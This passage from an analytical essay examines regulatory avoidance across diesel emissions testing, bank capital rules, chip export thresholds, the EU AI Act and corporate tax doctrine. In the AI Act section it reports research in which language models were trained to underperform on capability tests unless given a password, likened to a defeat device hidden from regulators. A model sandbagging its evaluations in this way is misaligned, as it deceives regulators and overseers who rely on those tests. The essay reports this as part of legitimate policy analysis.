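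The High Court judge decided that a defeat device must sense something about the test, which can include its boundary, and must be meant to make the emissions controls work better when it senses this. The court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), adds that it isn't enough to show that the controls are weaker outside test conditions. Both sides had agreed that the law didn't require the cars in this case to meet the test's limits on the road.

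Most of the allegations failed under this definition. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three vehicles with prohibited devices, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. The Mercedes device controlled the coolant temperature, and the company removed it in a December 2015 update. But the judge was not persuaded that the device had made the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

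She also concluded that most of the allegations would fail even if her definition was wrong, because the devices operated only in unusual conditions, because the claimants hadn't proved a loss of effectiveness, or for other legal reasons. But in that case she would have found devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. The definition therefore determines whether defeat devices were a fault of a few models or a normal part of how the industry designed diesels.

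The court also had to decide whether to follow the EU Court of Justice's post-Brexit rulings on these rules. *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, calls the outcome a significant victory for the manufacturers. Leigh Day says the judgment leaves the law in Great Britain significantly different from that in much of Europe. In October Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) confirms that they intend to. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

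The London definition would probably still catch a timer like Fiat's, since a timer set to the length of a test arguably senses the test's boundary. The definition gives manufacturers more freedom to use thermal windows, as long as they have some other reason, such as preventing engine deposits. The European reading removes that freedom, but courts applying it can condemn a manufacturer that was only protecting an engine, and they have to decide which conditions are normal and how much protection an engine needs. Cockerill's experience suggests this is hard. She had more than 10,000 pages of expert reports and found none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory.

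On-road limits avoid much of this difficulty because an inspector only has to show that a car emits too much NOx, not why. But an on-road test still needs set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can tune its engines to those ranges as it once tuned them to the laboratory test. If the ranges cover most real driving, an engine tuned to them still has to be clean most of the time.

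## Does closing a loophole end the avoidance or move it? Bank capital and chip export rules

On-road tests reduced what carmakers could gain from cheating but did not end the cheating. Bank regulators have rewritten their main safety rule several times since 1988, and US officials have done the same with their limits on chip exports since 2022. In both fields, we can estimate how much a firm could gain from a loophole before and after each revision.

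### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with *capital*, which is mainly money shareholders have invested and profits the bank has kept. If borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, so a bank with $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its depositors are in danger. Shareholders often want less capital than the public would, because the same profit is a higher return on a smaller investment, and because other people bear part of the cost when a bank fails.

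In 1988 central banks and supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a common minimum for bank capital. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel accord, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. It used only five weights, from 0 to 100 percent. Loans to the governments of rich countries generally counted at zero, loans to those countries' banks at 20 percent, home mortgages at 50 percent and loans to private companies at 100 percent. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

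The committee had considered a simpler ratio of capital to total assets, but preferred risk weights partly because a ratio that treats all assets alike discourages banks from holding safe ones, which earn less but require just as much capital. But weights leave a similar gap inside each category. A loan to a sound multinational and a loan to a struggling restaurant chain both required 8 percent capital, so a bank could sell the first, make more loans like the second and earn more interest on the same capital. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on the accord's effects, considered this one of two ways banks could make the accord less effective. The other was capital arbitrage, where a bank changes the legal form of a risk so that it requires less capital.

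David Jones, who took part in that review, described the main techniques in a 2000 paper. Most of them used *securitization*, in which a bank moves loans to a separate legal entity that pays for them by selling securities to investors. Suppose a bank sold $100 million of loans this way and promised to cover the first $3 million of losses. If losses rarely exceeded $3 million, the bank still had nearly all the risk, but US rules required at most $3 million of capital instead of $8 million. If the entity made the loans itself and the bank never owned them, the promise counted as an ordinary guarantee. The bank then needed only 8 percent of $3 million, or $240,000.

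### Loans that left the balance sheet and risks that stayed

A bank also takes a risk when it promises to lend later. The accord counted a guarantee as if the bank had already lent the whole amount, and a credit line of more than a year as if it had lent half. It counted a line of a year or less as zero, on the grounds that the risk was too small to matter. The committee described a longer maturity as broadly "a proxy for higher risk facilities".

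Banks used this proxy to build *conduits*, which *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies in detail. A conduit is a legal entity that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities, typically for three to five years. It pays for them by selling *commercial paper*, short-term debt that usually comes due within 30 days, so it has to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mostly money-market funds that wanted safe investments, so the bank promised to repay the paper in full if the conduit couldn't.

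If banks had promised unconditionally to pay, the promise would have been a credit guarantee, and supervisors would have required as much capital as if the banks held the assets themselves. So banks promised to pay unless the conduit's assets were in default, which made the promise a *liquidity guarantee*. They then defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a downgrade below investment grade or late payments rising above a set level. The conduit's commercial paper almost always came due before the assets could meet that definition. Investors were therefore protected almost as well as under a credit guarantee, though the banks held no capital against the liquidity guarantee.

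The capital required for $100 million of company loans depended on where the bank put them:

| Where the loans are | Share that counts | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | 100 percent | $8 million |
| In a conduit, with a credit line of over a year (1988 accord) | 50 percent | $4 million |
| In a conduit, with a credit line of a year or less (1988 accord) | 0 | 0 |
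| The same, in the United States from July 2004 | 10 percent | $0.8 million |
| The same, under the standard approach of the 2004 accord, Basel II | 20 percent | $1.6 million |

Conduit paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. By then it was the largest money-market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills. Citigroup sponsored $93 billion of it, slightly more than its core capital.

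Banks might have had other reasons to set up conduits, such as serving customers. To test this, Acharya and colleagues compared conduit use across 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. If the aim was to save capital, banks with little capital should have used liquidity guarantees most, and they did. When a bank's equity rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its exposure to conduits with these guarantees fell by about 40 percent of the average. The researchers found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital.

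The arrangement failed in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate. By December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Yet no investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money, and only 2.5 percent of all conduit paper defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks took most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming that conduits lost 5 to 15 percent of their assets.

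### A patch that made the loophole safer to use

US authorities had come close to ending the arrangement. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden debts in entities built much like conduits. In response, the board that sets American accounting standards moved to put conduits on banks' balance sheets, and the market stopped growing for about three years. But in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently let banks leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations and hold only a tenth of the usual capital against the liquidity guarantees. Commercial banks' paper with these guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

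Regulators tightened the rule by raising the charge from nothing to $0.8 million per $100 million of loans, but avoidance grew. The change removed the banks' main worry, that the whole discount might disappear, and a small, certain charge was better for them than a possible large one.

American banks also had to pass a test of capital against total assets, without risk weights. Conduits counted in this test if the new accounting rules put them on the balance sheet, but a bank could keep a conduit off by selling its *expected loss* to someone else. Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happens. If a conduit's $100 million of assets have a 0.2 percent chance of losing half their value, the expected loss is only $100,000. An investor who agreed to absorb the first $100,000 of losses took on the expected loss, but the bank still bore the other $49.9 million if the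 default happened. An industry group estimated that the notes banks sold to transfer expected losses came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

Supervisors in Spain and Portugal instead required the same capital whether a bank held assets itself or in a conduit. Banks in both countries set up no conduits. This is the best evidence from banking that closing a loophole can end a form of avoidance, because the rule removed the gain from using a conduit instead of narrowing a definition. Many Spanish savings banks still failed later because of property loans on their own balance sheets.

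### Letting banks measure their own risk

Basel II, the revised accord, was meant to fix the crude weights that had made safe company loans expensive to hold. Once supervisors had approved their statistical models, large banks could use them to estimate each borrower's risk, and a formula turned the estimates into a capital requirement.

A bank that reported less risk needed less capital. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans with two and a half years to run, and loses 45 percent of any loan that defaults. If it reports that 1 percent of the loans will default in a year, the formula requires about $7.4 million of capital. If it reports 0.5 percent, the formula requires about $5.6 million. Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a few extra defaults could be bad luck.

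Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested what banks did with this freedom in Germany, which introduced the new rules in 2007. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so some loans moved to the new system while others remained under the old one. This let the researchers use central bank records of individual loans to compare the two systems in the same years.

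Behn and colleagues' summary for the Cato Institute reports that banks assigned lower default probabilities to the loans under approved models, but those loans defaulted more often and lost more money. An earlier version of the study found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. When the researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year, the loan under a model still had a lower reported risk and a larger forecast error. This suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because banks moved their worst borrowers first.

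The underreporting could still be an honest mistake, because a model built on data from good years will be too optimistic in bad ones. But banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

The more precise rule also favored larger banks. Only they could afford to build the models, and the capital they saved let them increase lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the older method. Under Basel II, a better proxy that depended on the banks' own figures had replaced a crude one that regulators controlled.

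### Floors under the models

After the financial crisis, regulators kept the models but limited how much a bank could gain from them. Basel III, the third accord, added a *leverage ratio*, which requires core capital of at least 3 percent of total exposures regardless of risk. In 2017 the committee agreed on an *output floor*. Once it is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models can't be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

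The figures below apply the two limits to the same $100 million of company loans. They treat the loans as the bank's whole business and ignore differences in what counts as capital under each rule.

| Share of loans the bank expects to default each year | Capital under models alone | With the leverage ratio | With the leverage ratio and the full floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $7.4 million | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |
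| 0.5 percent | $5.6 million | $5.6 million | $5.8 million |
| 0.25 percent | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.8 million |
| 0.1 percent | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | $5.8 million |

When models alone set the capital requirement, a bank always gains by reporting a lower risk estimate, but with the full floor it gains nothing by going much below 0.5 percent. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank that is cautious about its mortgages can still be optimistic about its company loans.

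Banks soon found a modest way around the leverage ratio, called *window dressing*. Where supervisors look only at the last day of each quarter, some banks shrink for that day, mostly by cutting short-term lending against securities. A bank with $3 billion of capital might hold $115 billion of assets for most of the quarter, a ratio of 2.6 percent, then cut them to $100 billion on the last day and report 3 percent. American banks, which have to average their assets over the quarter, do much less of this. The Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable in 2018 and later told banks to disclose daily averages for the assets most involved.

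Governments have been slow to bring in the floor. In the European Union it started at 50 percent in 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain delayed its version until January 2027. US regulators proposed theirs in 2023, then began redrafting it after banks campaigned against it.

The most capital a bank can avoid holding against $100 million of company loans is a rough measure of progress. Under the 1988 accord, a bank could avoid all $8 million by using a conduit. The most it could avoid that way was $7.2 million under the American patch of 2004 and $6.4 million under Basel II's standard approach. The output floor limits the saving from models to $3.6 million at the EU's 2026 level, and will limit it to $2.2 million when fully in force. Avoidance took a new form after each patch, as Kane's regulatory dialectic predicts, but a bank can now gain much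 less per loan from the forms the new limits cover. Nobody knows how much lending has moved to funds and other firms outside bank regulation.

### Chips built to fit under a limit

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the threshold rose from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000, doubling roughly once a year. Officials raised it because ordinary foreign computers kept catching up, so the rule hurt American sellers without keeping comparable machines from foreign buyers. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

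In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, reduced the data rate of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It later turned its faster H100 into the H800 in a similar way.

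A year later, the department dropped the connection limit and restricted computing speed and speed relative to the chip's area. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that the department waived the usual 30-day wait and the new rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Within about a month there were reports of another Nvidia chip for China, the H20. It had about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or connection speeds.

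| Rule | Chip designed to fit under it | Months until the chip became known | Further months until the next rule | Computing speed compared with the original chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800, later H800 | 1 | 11 | About the same |
| October 2023 | H20 | 1 | 17 | About 15 percent of the H100 |

By Kane's measure of speed, the regulators did badly, and they did worse in the second round. The first rule went 1 month out of 12 without a known workaround, and the second went 1 month out of 18, despite Raimondo's promise. But this measure doesn't account for how useful each workaround chip was to a Chinese buyer. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for training, while a buyer would need six or seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100. The second rule therefore moved the avoidance to a chip that was much weaker for training, though not for running models.

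It is also debatable whether Nvidia used a loophole. A government that sets a numerical threshold has arguably decided that anything below it is safe to sell, and Nvidia sold the chips openly. In her warning, Raimondo treated the threshold as a proxy for a broader purpose, keeping China from getting chips useful for advanced AI. Her approach would combine a rule with something like a standard, since a firm that met the wording could still lose its market if officials disliked the result.

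The sequence then stopped for political reasons. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would license H20 sales to China after all. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Nvidia could now sell a powerful chip in China without designing around the 2023 limit, because the government had changed its view of the limit's purpose.

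Companies can also get around export rules without redesigning chips. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centers in other countries, such as Indonesia, so no restricted chip had to enter China.

### Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws use a similar proxy for models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes extra duties on developers of such models.

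Thresholds like these become outdated in two ways. Computing gets cheaper, so more developers cross the line, including some whose models are ordinary by then. Training methods also improve, so a model below the line can do what once required a model above it. If better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in just over two years. *The governance misspecification problem* illustrates the combined effect with the cost of training a system to classify images with 93 percent accuracy, which fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. An agency could raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models, as officials did with supercomputers, but it would then miss more of the capable models below the line.

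Developers can also aim to stay below a threshold. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways firms could avoid the AI Act while keeping to its wording. They cite estimates that complying can cost up to 400,000 euros, while the heaviest fines reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of global revenue. Firms therefore have reason to look for lawful ways to avoid the Act, which would spare them the compliance costs without risking a fine.

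They sort the methods by how much of the law a firm escapes:

- A firm can try to leave the Act's scope entirely. For example, it might have a person approve each of an AI system's recommendations and argue that the system isn't autonomous, although people tend to accept such advice too readily.
- It can claim an exemption, for instance by describing commercial work as scientific research, or by releasing a model as open source while holding back what others would need to use it.
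- It can accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. A developer could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under 10²⁵ operations, or spread the training over so many devices that nobody can easily count the operations.

Yew and colleagues note that little had been documented of firms doing these things under the Act, which was still new. They rely mainly on comparable cases. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition. The taxonomy therefore lists places to look for avoidance but doesn't estimate how much to expect. It also leaves out the frictions that stop firms from using many gaps in other laws.

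### Several crude limits or one precise one

Basel II was meant to make a single measure precise, but banks controlled the figures that went into it. Regulators can instead combine several simple limits, on the theory that a firm will find it hard to meet them all while defeating their purpose. The leverage ratio constrains a bank that holds many assets with low risk weights. If the bank responds by swapping safe assets for risky ones, it needs more capital under the risk weights. Nvidia met the 2022 chip export rule by reducing connection speed and the 2023 rule by reducing computing speed, each time keeping whatever the rule did not limit. A rule that capped computing speed, connections and memory separately would similarly leave a designer with fewer unrestricted features to preserve.

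Simple limits are also easier to check. Before Basel II took effect, Ward argued that markets and supervisors both fail to discipline banks, especially in developing countries, and favored "simpler and harsher" capital rules. Behn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the German data on the failure of a complex rule, but they did not test a simple one.

A second limit adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, as with Rost's three checks on central banks. American banks before the crisis were close to that situation. They faced both risk weights and a leverage test, but each largely ignored what was off the balance sheet, so a bank could get around both with a conduit that had a liquidity guarantee and a few expected-loss notes.

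A crude measure may also seem more reliable than it is while nobody is trying to manipulate it. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which plain leverage ratios predicted bank share returns during the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did. They think the plain ratio was more informative because banks were not managing it to satisfy regulators. Once regulators made it a requirement, some banks began shrinking their balance sheets at the end of the quarter to improve it, which is consistent with Goodhart's law. But shrinking for a day saves a bank much less than moving assets into a conduit for years.

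Having several limits also restricts more harmless conduct than having one. The Basel Committee worried in 1988 that a plain ratio would deter banks from holding safe assets. In November 2025, US regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks for a similar reason, saying it discouraged them from trading government bonds. The looser limit is still useful as a backstop if it is high enough to stop a bank that has badly underestimated its risks.

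The AI Act already has the beginnings of such a combination, because regulators can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities as well as its training computation. A small model that learned from a large one might stay under the computing threshold and still do well enough on ability tests to qualify. To avoid the classification, its developer would also have to make it do badly on those tests. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models to adjust their test performance when given a password, and they compare the technique to a defeat device. A developer who did this would have to hide it from the regulator, and would be much closer to evasion than one who had trained a smaller model.

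## Do tests of purpose hold where detailed rules fail? Corporate tax avoidance

Bank and chip regulators mostly respond to avoidance by changing a limit. Tax courts can also refuse to apply a rule to a transaction that fits the rule's wording but has nothing to do with its purpose. American courts trace this power to *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 1935.

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. By 1928 someone could sell the Monitor shares at a large profit. If United Mortgage sold them, it would owe tax on the gain, and Gregory would owe a surtax on the dividend that brought the money to her. So she took a different route:

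1. On September 18, 1928, she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, which left her with its only asset, the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

The tax statute exempted shares that an owner received under a plan of "reorganization". Its definition included a company's transfer of part of its assets to another company, if the first company's shareholders controlled the second after the transfer. United Mortgage had made such a transfer to Averill, which Gregory controlled. She therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, after deducting part of what she had paid for United Mortgage. The tax commissioner wanted to tax the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend.

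The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, sided with Gregory. Every step had really happened, and the board thought that the more detailed a statute is, the less room judges have to read anything into it. The Second Circuit reversed the decision on appeal in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). It agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But it said a transaction can match the dictionary definition of each word in a statutory sentence and still not be what Congress meant by the whole sentence.

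Justice Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, also set Gregory's motive aside and asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". A reorganization meant rearranging a business, and Averill never had a business. It existed for six days to move shares from one owner to another, so Sutherland called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

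### From one case to a statute

Courts built several overlapping doctrines on this reasoning. Under *substance over form*, they tax what people actually did, regardless of its legal form. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, they treat formally separate steps as one event. They may ask whether the parties had committed themselves to finishing the series, whether each step would have been pointless without the others, or whether the parties intended the final result from the start. Gregory's steps amount to a dividend under any sensible version of the doctrine.

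The *economic substance doctrine* denies tax benefits to a transaction that changes nothing except the tax bill. For years, some courts upheld a transaction that had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, while others required both. Courts also disagreed about which non-tax benefits counted, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*. In 2004 a trial judge wrote that using the doctrine to override "mere compliance" with the tax code would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court threw out that decision two years later, but the trial judge's ruling helped persuade Congress to put the doctrine into law. The Bush administration had resisted such a law because it feared that a statute would reduce judges' freedom, according to a tax lawyer quoted in *The Overreaction to Codification*.

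The 2010 law, section 7701(o) of the tax code, settled the disagreement in the government's favor. A transaction now has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose for it. This test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", which courts must decide as if Congress had never passed the law. The law also added a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the transaction, according to the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011). Liability is strict, so a taxpayer can't escape the penalty by showing that a lawyer approved the plan.

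Other countries have written *general anti-avoidance rules* with different tests. Australia's, from 1981, applies when the dominant purpose was to get a tax benefit. Canada's, from 1988, adds a test of whether the transaction misuses the provisions it relies on. Britain's, from 2013, covers only "abusive" arrangements. The tax authority has to show that the taxpayer's plan "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which is harder than persuading a judge that the plan was unreasonable. It must also consult an independent panel before it uses the rule. Since 2016 a taxpayer who loses can owe a penalty of 60 percent of the tax. Britain thus protects ordinary tax planners more than the United States does, but punishes the worst cases more heavily.

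### A $15 million loss for $150,002

In the late 1990s, accounting and law firms began selling ready-made tax plans to many clients at once. One of the best known was Son of BOSS, named after an earlier plan called the bond and options sales strategy. Its users claimed more than $6 billion in improper tax benefits.

Three brothers named Ervin bought one version of the plan after selling their Kentucky cable television business in 1999 for a gain of about $13.5 million each. The accounting firm BDO Seidman had devised the plan in a division called "Tax $ells", according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS gets victory in major tax shelter case* (2007).

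A later ruling, *Jade Trading, LLC et al v. USA*, gives the figures. Each brother's company paid the insurer AIG $15,000,020 for an option to buy 290.54 million euros at $1.0840 each. It also sold AIG an option on the same number of euros at $1.0850, for $14,850,018. Each company therefore paid only the difference of $150,002, plus $84,100 to open an account.

Each company then put its two options into a partnership and left soon afterwards. A partner's tax loss on leaving depends on his *basis*, roughly the amount tax law treats him as having invested. The brothers included the option they had bought in their basis, at $15 million, but ignored the obligation under the option they had sold, on the theory that they might never have to meet it.

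| For each brother | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain on the business | About $13.5 million |
| Net cost of the options | $150,002 |
| Most the options could pay | $290,540 |
| Best possible profit after the account fee | $56,438 |
| Investment claimed for tax purposes | About $15 million |

The options could pay no more than $290,540 because the two exchange rates were only a tenth of a cent apart. If the options expired worthless, each brother would lose $234,102 including the account fee, but the tax loss would offset his whole gain and save him about $2.7 million at the 20 percent rate on long-term capital gains. Promoters also charged for such plans, often in proportion to the tax loss. At an assumed 5 percent, the fee would be $750,000. An investor would pay that only to save tax, because it is more than five times what the options could earn before any fees but less than a third of the tax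 saved.

In December 2007, in the first Son of BOSS case to go to trial, Judge Williams of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the transaction lacked economic substance. An appeals court upheld that conclusion in 2010 but reversed another part of the decision, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *K2 Trading Ventures, LLC, v. USA* (2011), which concerned a very similar plan. The family that owned the door maker Therma-Tru also lost in court after using the shelter on a $450 million gain. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the court upheld penalties although the family had relied on tax lawyers, and that the shelter eventually brought down the law firm that marketed it.

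The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had announced in 2000 that it would challenge these plans. It offered a settlement in 2004 and had collected about $3.2 billion by the following March. But some users escaped, even though the doctrine could have defeated their plans, because the government acted too late. The usual deadline for reassessing a tax return was three years, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that overstating one's basis didn't extend it to six. Congress extended the deadline for such cases in 2015.

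### Why rare transactions become common

Legislators could have written a rule about contingent obligations in partnerships, and Treasury eventually did. The legal scholar David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a tax system that relies on such rules will become steadily more complicated. Rule writers in other fields can ignore rare cases, but a rare case in tax may become common once taxpayers notice that it saves them money.

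A tax definition might give the right result for 10,000 ordinary mergers a year and the wrong one for a strange merger that happens once a decade. The error costs almost nothing until an adviser discovers that the strange merger is tax-free and can sell it to hundreds of clients. To prevent this with detailed rules alone, drafters have to deal in advance with transactions that nobody would otherwise enter into, and each added provision has its own borderline cases for advisers to study. A standard that disallows abusive transactions lets drafters keep the simple definition.

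This complicates Kaplow's advice to reserve standards for rare conduct, because the wording of a tax rule helps determine which conduct is rare. Weisbach also doubts that society loses much when a standard discourages tax planning. Unlike a new medicine, which makes people better off, a new shelter only moves the tax burden to someone else and uses up skilled people's time.

### When Treasury's patch failed and the standard held

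A recent case tested both a patch and a standard on the same gap in the tax law. In December 2017 Congress changed how foreign profits are taxed. American companies would owe tax each year on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earned, and could then usually deduct the dividends those subsidiaries sent home. But the yearly tax applied only to a company that owned the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year.

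Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, called this a "last day of year rule/mismatch" and began planning around it within six months. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes the resulting plan, Project Soy, which went through sixteen versions. Over four days in December 2018, related companies made deals with one another that gave a Belgian subsidiary $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. The American part of the group then sold its stake in the subsidiary to the group's British parent before the year ended. Because of the subsidiary's new earnings, tax law treated the $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend, and the new deduction canceled the tax on it. The earnings also were not subject to the yearly tax, because no American company owned the subsidiary on the last day of the year.

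Treasury issued a regulation in June 2019 that closed the gap retroactively to the start of 2018. Liberty Global paid the tax, then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because Treasury hadn't first published it for public comment, but the court then rejected the refund under the economic substance doctrine. Liberty Global had admitted that the first three of its four steps didn't meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial purpose other than tax. An appeals panel upheld the decision by two votes to one in April 2026.

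The company had argued that its steps were "basic business transactions", such as forming a company or choosing how the tax code classifies it, and that Congress meant to exempt these. The majority looked at the four steps together and reasoned that if a basic step could protect a whole scheme, advisers would quickly add one to every scheme. McBarnet and Whelan had predicted that exceptions would gradually turn a standard back into rules. The majority saw that risk and refused to create the exception.

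Judge Allison Eid argued in dissent that if the doctrine applies to every transaction without economic substance, the word "relevant" in the statute has no effect. She would apply the doctrine only when a provision depends on some economic reality that a court can check, and not when it lets companies choose when to sell or how to classify a subsidiary. She thought the majority was "effectively handing the government a blank check". In August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, over the dissent of Eid and two others.

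Business groups had supported the request. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the relevance requirement a guardrail, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* compared the government's approach to "I know it when I see it". A paper industry association objected that companies could face strict penalties without fair notice of the standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. In November 2025 the US Tax Court unanimously held in a different case that judges must decide relevance separately. The law firm Davis Polk advises that taxpayers outside the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several nearby states, should be able to rely on that ruling. Companies therefore do face uncertainty, since the same plan could succeed in one state and fail in another.

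*Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026) defends the majority. It argues that courts could apply their own version of the doctrine whatever the statute means by "relevant", and that the penalty would still apply because it also covers "any similar rule of law".

The objection about uncertainty is weak for a scheme like Project Soy, because a company can avoid the uncertainty by not taking steps that have no purpose besides saving tax. If a court denies the tax benefit, that company loses everything it hoped to gain, whereas a company that built a factory to make things still has the factory. The objection is stronger when Congress offers a tax benefit to encourage an investment that would otherwise lose money. If investors in clean energy fear that a court will disregard their tax credits, some of them won't build, and the standard will defeat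 the statute's purpose.

### Court victories and company behavior

The penalty for using a shelter is smaller than it looks, because a company pays it only if the IRS examines the plan and wins. Suppose a plan saves $100 of tax, and a company that loses in court has to pay the $100 plus a 20 percent penalty. If the IRS examines half of all such plans and wins nine times in ten, the company has a 55 percent chance of keeping the $100 and a 45 percent chance of paying an extra $20, for an average gain of $46. Ignoring fees and interest, the plan is profitable on average unless the chance of being examined and losing is above 83 percent. That threshold falls to 71 percent with a 40 percent penalty and to about 63 percent with Britain's 60 percent penalty.

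Liberty Global's conduct fits this arithmetic. It carried out Project Soy eight years after Congress passed the statute, while its advisers watched for new regulations that might close the gap. But one company is weak evidence about the rest, and companies that dropped a plan because of the statute don't appear in court records.

Mass-marketed shelters like Son of BOSS became much less common after the mid-2000s. But Congress and the IRS had also made promoters disclose their shelters and keep lists of clients, and prosecutors had pursued firms that sold shelters. The accounting firm KPMG paid $456 million in 2005 to settle a criminal case over several of them. Because all of this happened within a few years, the decline doesn't show how much the doctrine contributed.

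Part of the response to the Liberty Global ruling has been documentation. Davis Polk advised companies to preserve evidence of the non-tax business reasons for their transactions, and *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026) addressed the same need two weeks after the decision. A company that has to write down its non-tax reasons may discover that it has none and drop the plan. It may also hire someone to write more convincing reasons, in which case the purpose test becomes another proxy that a company can satisfy without a real business purpose.

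Court decisions also come late. The Ervins' case took eight years to reach its first ruling, and Liberty Global's took eight years to reach the end of its appeal. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports that in 2026 the court upheld the government's rejection of more than $170 million in dividend deductions that a trading firm had claimed for 2012. Delay does less harm in tax cases than in Kane's account of banking, because the government can still collect the overdue tax with interest.

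### Profits that move abroad

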